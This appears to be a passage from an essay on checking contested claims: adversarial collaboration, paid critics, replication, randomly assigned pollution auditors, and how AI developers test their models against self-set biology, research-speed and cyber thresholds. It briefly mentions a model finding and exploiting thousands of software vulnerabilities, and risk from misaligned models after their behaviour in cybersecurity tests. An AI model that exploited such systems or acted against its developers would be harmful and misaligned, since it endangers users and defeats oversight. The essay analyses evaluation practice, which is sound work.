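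Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said that the results supported their overall view, and that the researchers may have missed the synchronisation because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They added that the final analysis had chosen electrodes by looser rules than the plan set out, and that the synchronisation might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. On the other side, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* emphasises that the prefrontal cortex responded when images appeared, within a predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds, although the joint plan had specified 300 to 500 milliseconds.

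Some of these replies may be right. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that twelve electrodes is a small number. But both sides had approved the methods before seeing the results, so readers can tell which objections came afterwards. The neutral researchers announced no winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test planned in monkeys and mice, where researchers can place electrodes more densely.

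Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that the collaboration ran into the same aggressive conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid. Some critics have called integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because it seems to imply that consciousness is very widespread in nature. Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, reject the label. They think the theory explains autonomy better than it explains consciousness, and that this gap has attracted much of the criticism.

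The experiment partly supports both sides of that argument. The theory's supporters named a result that would count against it, which Popper couldn't get Adler to do, and that result occurred. But the failed prediction was about how the brain implements what the theory describes. Ferrante and colleagues warn that supporters of either theory could change that part and keep the mathematical or computational core, which the experiment didn't test.

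### What the method achieves and what it costs

Only the income study ended with rivals agreeing on an answer. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman wrote that they had disagreed at the start and still did. Kekecs and colleagues planned to ask their panel later whether the process had been useful. Four cases can't show how often people change their minds, especially since collaborations that break down are less likely to be published.

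Mellers and colleagues think a collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results and new hypotheses to test, not by whether the rivals end up agreeing. Theirs did, since none of them had expected the extra questions to matter so much. They also enjoyed it more than exchanging hostile articles, and wanted journal editors to require rivals to collaborate before, or instead of, publishing separate critiques.

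That would be a heavy requirement in some fields. The Linda experiments needed only short questionnaires, and some of the students received one dollar each. But the precognition panel took nine months to agree on a design and more than two years to collect the data, and the consciousness study began in 2018 and appeared in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *What a contest of consciousness theories really proved* (2023) describes that study as the first result from a series of collaborations started by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Few researchers have a sponsor willing to wait that long.

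The method also needs two sides that predict different results, and a result that will arrive soon enough to be useful. Opponents have collaborated on forecasts of AI risk too, but the events they dispute may be decades away. Opponents must also be willing to take part, and those who agree may be more moderate than the critics who refuse. Both sides have something to lose, so they may settle on a test that neither is likely to fail badly. In the consciousness study, a theory could often avoid failing by being right about just one feature of an image, a rule that Ferrante and colleagues themselves call lenient.

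Rivals can also share a mistake, as Kahneman and Killingsworth did about the shape of the happiness data. An opponent makes a test better at distinguishing a theory from the opponent's own alternative, but not necessarily from other alternatives. In the consciousness study, for example, some of the predictions are shared by other theories that also place consciousness at the front or the back of the brain.

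*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the study's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the two theories. Participants consciously saw every image, so the brain activity might reflect image processing that happens with or without awareness. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to find where the theories fail, and that a failure is harder to excuse when people see the images clearly. Someone who rejected both theories might still have asked for a comparison with images that participants were shown but never noticed.

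## Hired critics, independent replications and assigned auditors

Most claims have no organised opponent who will spend years on a joint study. But a claimant can hire critics, other researchers can repeat the study without asking permission, and a regulator can send someone to check the result. Each of these checks takes a different decision away from the claimant.

| | Critic | Replicator | Auditor |
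|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Looks for faults in the design, data or analysis | Runs the study again and collects new data | Checks whether the reported result is true |
| What the claimant no longer controls | Who looks for faults | Who runs the test | Who judges the result |
| What the claimant usually still controls | Whether to act on the criticism | The original choice of measure | The claim and often the cut-off |

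### Paying people to find faults

*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes a 2020 trial of red-team review, for which Nicholas Coles and three colleagues offered a finished study they were about to send to a journal. The organisers chose five critics at random from 22 volunteers, matching them to roles such as statistics, study design and checking the computer code. Each critic got $200, three weeks and full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers donated up to $100 to charity for each critical error. A neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, read the authors' replies and decided which errors counted.

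The critics filed 107 reports, in which Arslan found 18 separate critical issues, 5 of them major. The exercise cost $1,000 in fees and $660 in donations. Two of the major errors were unknown limitations of a key manipulation (something the experimenters vary to see its effect), and one concerned the calculation of how many participants the study needed. The critics also found a wrongly reported statistical test and missing information about the sample. Editing could fix the article's reporting but not the manipulation, because the data had already been collected. Coles and his colleagues put off submitting the article and began a new study.

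Lakens and Tiokhin think the same criticism would have improved the study substantially if it had come before the experiment. They used a finished study only because following one from the start would have taken too long for a first trial. Early critics also don't know the result, so they can't be more lenient because they like it. But critics can't catch a misreported test until the study is written up, so a study may need criticism at both stages. The trial had no comparison group, and Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that hiring critics is feasible.

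They decided against offering the critics co-authorship, because critics would then have lost a publication if their criticism made the paper unpublishable. A flat fee meant that critics earned the same whatever they found. One critic writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020) that someone working for the authors didn't have to judge whether the study was important or new, as journal reviewers must. A good reviewer of statistics or code may not be able to judge that.

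The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme pays people to check published articles, much as technology companies pay bug bounties for reports of software faults. Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) for each highly cited paper they check, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of any errors they find, according to an article by Malte Elson quoted in Slashdot's *Pay Researchers To Spot Errors in Published Papers*. Authors can earn bonuses too, even when the reviewers find only minor errors, which may make taking part less embarrassing. Two early participants interviewed in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* want scientists to attach less stigma to mistakes.

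ERROR checks a paper only if its authors agree. *The ERROR project* reports four completed reviews in an early count, one of which found a major error in a core conclusion. About 100 reviews are planned over four years. One in four is not a good estimate of the rate of major errors in science as a whole, because authors who expect reviewers to find errors can refuse. Reviewers also can't do much in fields where researchers don't share their materials.

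Even critics with full access mostly have to accept the data as recorded. If an assistant recorded scores carelessly, the files may still look orderly. Someone has to run the study again to find out whether the result holds.

### Who repeats the study

Matthew Makel and Jonathan Plucker searched the complete history of 100 leading education journals and found that only 0.13% of articles were replications. *Study details shortage of replication in education research* (2014) reports that the replications' success rate depended on who did them.

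| Who repeated the study | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The original authors, in the same publication | 88.7% |
| A team with at least one original author, in a new publication | 70.6% |
| An entirely new team | 54% |

Bias could explain the gap, but so could other factors. The original authors know details of the procedure that the article leaves out. New teams may choose findings they already doubt, or work with different pupils. Selective publication probably matters too, because authors whose second experiment fails may leave it out or give up on the article.

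If researchers' repeats of their own experiments were good evidence, effects they had shown more than once should do better when other people test them. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, checked this with the 100 psychology studies repeated by the Open Science Collaboration and found that such effects did no better than effects shown only once.

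Defenders of a finding sometimes blame failed replications on unskilled replicators. In *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, Protzko and Schooler (2020) looked at 100 attempts to repeat five studies and found that success was unrelated to the replicator's h-index, a score based on citations of their work. Eminence doesn't seem to help, but the h-index is a poor guide to whether someone can run a particular experiment as well as its inventor.

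### Researchers who test their favourite therapy

Psychotherapy researchers often test treatments they invented or believe in, and they call this attachment allegiance. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies). The average correlation between allegiance and treatment effects was 0.26, which means that allegiance accounted for about 7% of the variation in those effects. The correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias, so their own beliefs may have influenced their results.

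Researchers may prefer a treatment because it works better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this explanation with 29 comparisons between therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder that are about equally effective. If researchers' allegiance only reflected real differences between treatments, it should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation in them.

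It's still possible that researchers deliver their own treatment better than other people do. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. The odds ratio in favour of therapy was 1.31 times as large when an author had developed the therapy or had trained or supervised the therapists. If 30% of patients recovered without the therapy and 46% recovered with it in a trial run by outsiders, about 53% would recover with it in a trial with such an author. The true difference could be much smaller, since the margin of error runs from 1.03 to 1.66, and in 12 of the meta-analyses the outsiders' trials had the better results. The ratio was 2.39 when the author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists.

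Dragioti and colleagues found no such advantage in trials that assessed whether therapists were delivering the treatment as intended. The ratio was 0.99 in those trials and 1.54 in the rest, though the margins of error overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, it could be because allegiant researchers usually deliver the treatment better, and checking brings everyone's therapists up to the same standard. Checking might also restrain researchers who would otherwise bend the procedure in their own favour.

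When choosing a therapy, a clinic without the developers' skill should expect worse results than the developers report, whether they exaggerate their results or really do get better ones through skill.

Researchers can also make a treatment look better by comparing it with a weak version of its rival. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* reports that researchers in many trials of humanistic therapy favoured the competing treatment, and that the humanistic therapy they offered was often not genuine. One remedy is to let supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial. This borrows from adversarial collaboration, but the two sides don't have to agree on a theory or write an article together.

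### Repeating AI safety research

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), independent replication is uncommon in AI, and researchers have little incentive to break published results. The paper proposes treating every safety claim as provisional until several teams have tried to break it, and rewarding those teams at least as well as the people who made the discovery.

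Systematic replication of AI safety papers has barely begun, so the field has no replication rate yet to compare with the 36% that the Open Science Collaboration found in psychology. One planned team intends to rebuild each study from its written description, since rerunning the original code would mostly show that the code works. Even a small replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing. AI companies may already repeat experiments when they want to use the methods, but outsiders don't see the results.

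The organisers expect most papers to hold up with a few minor problems. They think influential papers are rarely simply wrong and are more often incomplete. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has acknowledged that its original account of an experiment in adversarial training (training a model on examples chosen to make it fail) was misleading in places. A replicator could reproduce every number in such an account and still leave readers misled.

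If the team can't reproduce a result, it plans to consult the authors and, if they still disagree, publish their comment with its report. Authors need this right of reply because the replicator may have made the mistake. But they couldn't stop the check by refusing to take part, as they can under ERROR.

AI agents could make replication much cheaper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday, which reproduced claims from some papers but failed on several that its developers have good reason to trust. The developers therefore don't treat its failures as a sign of fundamental problems in the original research.

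Suppose an agent can reproduce 60% of true results and 10% of false ones, and a reader thinks a result is 80% likely to be true. If the agent reproduces it, the reader should become 96% confident, but if the agent fails, confidence should fall only to 64%. So an unreliable agent can provide good evidence for a result but only weak evidence against it, as long as it seldom reproduces false ones. Faraday's developers were also not complete outsiders, since they or people they knew had written some of the papers in the collection.

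### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Money can bias the person who checks a result, just as belief can bias the researcher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake. In medicine, Oostrom's study, mentioned earlier, found that drug trials favour their sponsors' products. But comparisons like these can't fully separate the effect of payment from other differences. Duflo and colleagues did so more convincingly by running a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

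Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system the experiment covered, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution. The regulator could take away a firm's certificate for false reports, but it did little checking. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

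The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system in which Duflo and colleagues assigned each plant an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

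Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a type of air pollution, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Auditors were especially fond of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
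|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% and narrowed the average gap between the auditors' figures and the back-checks by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table suggests.

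Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

Actual pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, according to independent measurements taken about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

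The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300, but they warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer.

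### What made the auditors more honest

The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on each other. When plants choose their auditors, an audit firm gains business by being known as lenient, and occasional back-checks may not outweigh that incentive. Random assignment removes it, but the auditor still needs enough money to do the work. Higher pay alone would do little, since auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

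The evidence about pay and the fear of being caught is weaker, because it doesn't come from randomised comparisons and something else could have caused the results. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just when the accuracy bonuses began. Firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent back-check there, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings too.

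Auditors could enter the plants and take samples under both systems, so access doesn't explain the improvement. Access probably mattered more for the hired critics, who couldn't have checked the data and code without it. But access only lets auditors find faults, and they still need a reason to report them.

The audit firms were already separate from the plants under the old system, and they still filed false reports. The new system changed who chose the audit firms, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their work. The same questions apply to the independent evaluators of AI models.

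Even honest auditors in Gujarat checked plants only against limits the government had set. If the plants had set their own limits, an honest auditor could have certified a very dirty plant.

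## The pass/fail conditions AI developers set for their own models

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, AI developers mostly set their own limits. They publish these limits in company policies called safety frameworks. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add new safeguards.

Companies began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Nine of the twelve policies had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping development.

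### How a framework works as a test

A developer starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, works out how a model might contribute to it, and then describes the level of ability that would be worrying. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic named the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's threshold was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked whether a model would add "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

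The three thresholds sound alike, but a model's result can depend on what it is compared with. A model may add little to what a novice can find online in 2026 but a lot to what the same novice could have found in 2021.

Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean helping people make weapons. Instead, the developer picks proxies, such as multiple-choice questions, written attack plans or harmless laboratory tasks, and may set a cut-off for each. Its staff then try to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation) and use the scores to decide whether it has crossed the threshold. The company publishes the verdict in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, and decides how to respond.

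One company usually makes all of these decisions. A verdict of "not crossed" also depends on auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described, namely that the proxies track the real ability and that the staff got the model to perform as well as it can.

### A biology threshold in a 2026 system card

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The public version, Fable 5.2, is the same model with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

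Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as having crossed it. CB-2 covers new ones. A model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the rare experts the team would otherwise need to design and use such a weapon. Anthropic chose this wording itself. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has treated new and known weapons separately since version 3.0, released in February 2026.

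To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use it on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and had graders rate their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, a less powerful Anthropic model. Most participants (13 of 16 on one problem, 14 of 16 on the other) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also found that the model misjudged which technical details mattered and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

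Amazon's team committed to a 10% cut-off, which anyone who thinks it too lenient can dispute. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 but complains that outsiders can't tell what higher number would have changed it.

Without a cut-off, a developer can decide which scores matter after seeing them. Mythos 5.2 looks far from dangerous on feasibility, but less so on speed. If the teams used the full 16 hours, or two working days, then 15 days of work means a speed-up of about 7.5 times. The same calculation for Opus 5.5 gives about 4.2. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way for a model to reach its upper weapons threshold. The speed-up doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold, because the graders' estimates are rough and producing an infeasible plan quickly isn't worth much. But Anthropic could have reported the same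 data as a pass on feasibility and a near miss on speed.

The verdict also depends on very few people. Only three experts gave feedback on how much the previous version, Mythos 5.1, could help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks. In one automated test, which involved designing genetic material, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50 at Anthropic's prices, less than half an hour of a specialist's time would cost. A larger allowance might have raised its score.

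Mahajan objected in an online post that Anthropic had run out of time and skipped the slower human studies of Opus 5, released in July 2026, even though the model did about as well as Mythos 5 or better on nearly every automated biology test. Mahajan accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called its reasoning deeply flawed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also argues from a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very little risk of acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new warning signs. This shortcut is sensible if Anthropic tested Fable 5 well, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

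gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement push verdicts towards "not crossed", because a developer that can't show danger tends to report that there is none. Anthropic has at times reversed this default. In 2025 it switched on stronger protections for Opus 4 without being sure that the model had reached the threshold. Under a rule like that, a weak test leads to more caution instead of less.

### Ruling out the AI research threshold

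Developers also set thresholds for models that speed up AI research, since faster progress could bring other dangers before people are prepared for them. Anthropic changed the basis for its verdicts on this threshold several times in two years.

In early 2025 the evidence was mostly scores on research tasks. On part of RE-Bench, a set of such tasks made by METR, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the model before it. METR had already got 0.51 from that earlier model, so the two teams' scores for it differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain the difference. On Google DeepMind's only AI research test, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 once the company allowed several attempts instead of one. Outsiders usually can't tell whether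 a low score comes from a weak model or from weak testing.

By late 2025 the models scored close to the top of all Anthropic's AI research tests, so it could no longer use low scores to rule anything out. Instead, it asked heavy users of the model how much faster they worked with it. Their estimates had a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which would mean that the real speed-up was smaller and Anthropic's verdict safer than it looked. Even if people do work twice as fast, the pace of research may not double, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

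Anthropic relied on a staff survey again in February 2026, when it argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was worth little because too few people had taken part and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one person's blank answer as a no. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including private tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress.

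METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests of the model. So the claim was probably true but Anthropic's test of it was poor, which closely fits Mayo's distinction between a probable claim and a well-tested one. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced any researchers, which Anthropic had overlooked in its argument.

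A later version of the argument addressed speed. An online summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, gives the current threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that was less confident. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

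After reading the private version, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks measuring the speed-up for itself, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the threshold counts only that share, a doubling of the pace becomes a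 speed-up of about 1.8, which is below the threshold. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the information could help competitors.

A few days after METR published, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold. Mowshowitz accepted the biology conclusion but not this one, because METR had just estimated the speed-up at about 1.9, possibly as high as 3.

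The threshold is numerical, which CB-2's doesn't seem to be, but the number still didn't settle the result. When the best estimate is 1.9 and the range includes 2, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer fails if it must show that the true value is below 2, but passes if it may continue until someone shows that the value is above 2.

### Cyber thresholds at three companies

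Thresholds for cyberattacks differ more between companies than thresholds for biology do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording side by side.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets | Not stated |
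| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Without human help, the model finds and builds working attacks on many well-defended critical systems, or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps enough with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | |

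Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's threshold cover roughly the same danger. But OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Suppose a model can break into company networks by itself, but its developer lets only a few security teams use it. It would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Google DeepMind's, because little extra harm would result. So two models that are both reported as "below the cyber threshold" may not have met the same condition.

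The wording also doesn't specify what score would be too high. In 2025, OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber ability partly because its models didn't do well enough on professional hacking exercises. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't state a cutoff.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but described the exact threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category without specifying either. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but no test result commits it to any action.

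Two months later Anthropic finished Mythos Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model found thousands of unknown weaknesses across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Although Anthropic had no cyber threshold, it took about the most cautious step available when it decided not to release the model generally and gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work.

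In June Anthropic trained a model still more capable than Mythos Preview and released it to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. It gave a version without those safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic had changed its decision about releasing a model this capable within about two months, and the main visible difference was the safeguards. That may well have been reasonable, but Anthropic had stated no condition for release. Releasing Mythos Preview in April would therefore have broken no stated rule, and nobody can check whether Fable 5's safeguards met the standard that had kept Mythos Preview back.

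### How well the reports support their verdicts

System cards from the first half of 2025 mostly didn't explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of its four biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth. It still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't state what result would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on biology and published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned cut-offs for many of its tests of Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't say what they meant or which ones counted towards the verdict.

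A cut-off can stay in use after it stops being useful, as happened with one of Anthropic's biology tests. In the card for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that models had become so good at the test that it could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that its models were below the test's cut-off and didn't mention the earlier warning.

None of this shows that the models were dangerous. A model can score high on written tests and still give little real help, as the laboratory trial of novices suggests. But a reader can't estimate how often a dangerous model would have passed, and so can't judge how much evidence of safety the pass provides.

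Publishing more about these tests would help, though some details would be risky to release. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) observe that summaries of attempts to get weapons help out of a model almost never give the reasons for the threshold. They regard Mythos Preview as an example of unusually good disclosure, with a technical report, a risk assessment and outside evaluations, but Anthropic blacked out key parts of the risk report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some test materials must stay secret, and propose that developers shouldn't use a claim nobody can check even in confidence to justify releasing a model.

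The frameworks also leave much unspecified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider", which left important steps to the company's discretion.

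Stelling and colleagues also had leeway in their scoring. They work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and three of them had helped write the scheme behind the criteria. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that low marks may be natural in such a young field, and that a company may do better or worse in practice than its policy promises. But they published a score, a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can challenge any mark they think is unfair, which system cards seldom make possible.

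### When developers change the conditions

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. One of the institute's seven reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This is a reason to be cautious about the institute's grades, but there is less reason to doubt its account of the promises, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

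Anthropic's reason, according to its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was that it couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts his remarks to *TIME* and cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

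Developers have good arguments on their side. They know their models better than anyone else, and some of the important evidence (such as how much faster their own research is going) exists only inside the company. The first thresholds were guesses about abilities that no model had yet. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that people are only beginning to understand how to assess these risks, and a precise number chosen too early could be wrong. The argument about competitors also has some force, because if a cautious company pauses and a careless one doesn't, the world may end up no safer. A developer that could never revise its framework would be stuck with its worst early guesses, much as Rubin's researcher would have to run a statistical test already known to be unsuitable.

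But a pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer can revise the threshold after a failure. Suppose a test fails 80% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. A reader who initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe should be about 83% confident that it is safe after it passes. Now suppose that after half of all failures, the developer decides, perhaps sincerely, that the threshold was wrong and loosens it until the model passes. Dangerous models then pass 60% of the time and safe ones 97.5%, so a pass should leave the same reader only about 62% confident.

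The result changes if the developer revises the condition only when the model really is safe. Safe models then always pass and dangerous ones still pass only 20% of the time, so the test becomes slightly better. Revision is learning to the extent that it happens more often for safe models than for dangerous ones. Nobody can observe that directly, but a reason the developer had before the model failed is better evidence of it than one found afterwards. It also helps if the developer reports results under both the old and new conditions, and if the new condition is at least as easy to fail. Changes that go against the developer's interests are especially reassuring.

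Some of Anthropic's changes look like learning by these standards. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it did this because of new information about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. It gained nothing obvious from the change. Anthropic also put a figure on how much its research had sped up, which answered a public criticism from METR and made Anthropic's own verdict harder to defend.

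The weaker promise to pause is different because Kaplan justified it by pointing to competitors. A competitor's progress isn't evidence that Anthropic's own models are less dangerous or that the old threshold was in the wrong place. It may justify releasing a risky model, but then the company should say that it has accepted more risk, instead of letting readers think it has measured the risk better.

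The dropped cyber category is harder to classify. Anthropic may have concluded that no workable threshold existed, or it may have preferred not to have one. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of every change to their frameworks and the reason for it. Without such a log, outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a weakened commitment.

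## Safety claims that rest on finding nothing

A drug company runs a trial hoping to find a difference between its drug and a placebo. A developer that says its model gives novices no dangerous help hopes to find no difference between people with the model and people without it. The usual statistical rules suit the drug company's case. The 5% significance level limits how often a useless drug appears to work, and a company that recruits too few patients mostly harms itself, because it will probably miss the benefit it wants to show. The developer has the opposite incentive, because a small sample, a strict significance level or a half-hearted search makes a real danger harder to find, and the safety claim passes if nobody finds one.

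### A study too small to notice a doubling

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task using the internet, and 20% can with a model's help. The developer doesn't know these rates. It tests 50 novices in each group and will call the model safe if the difference between the groups is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

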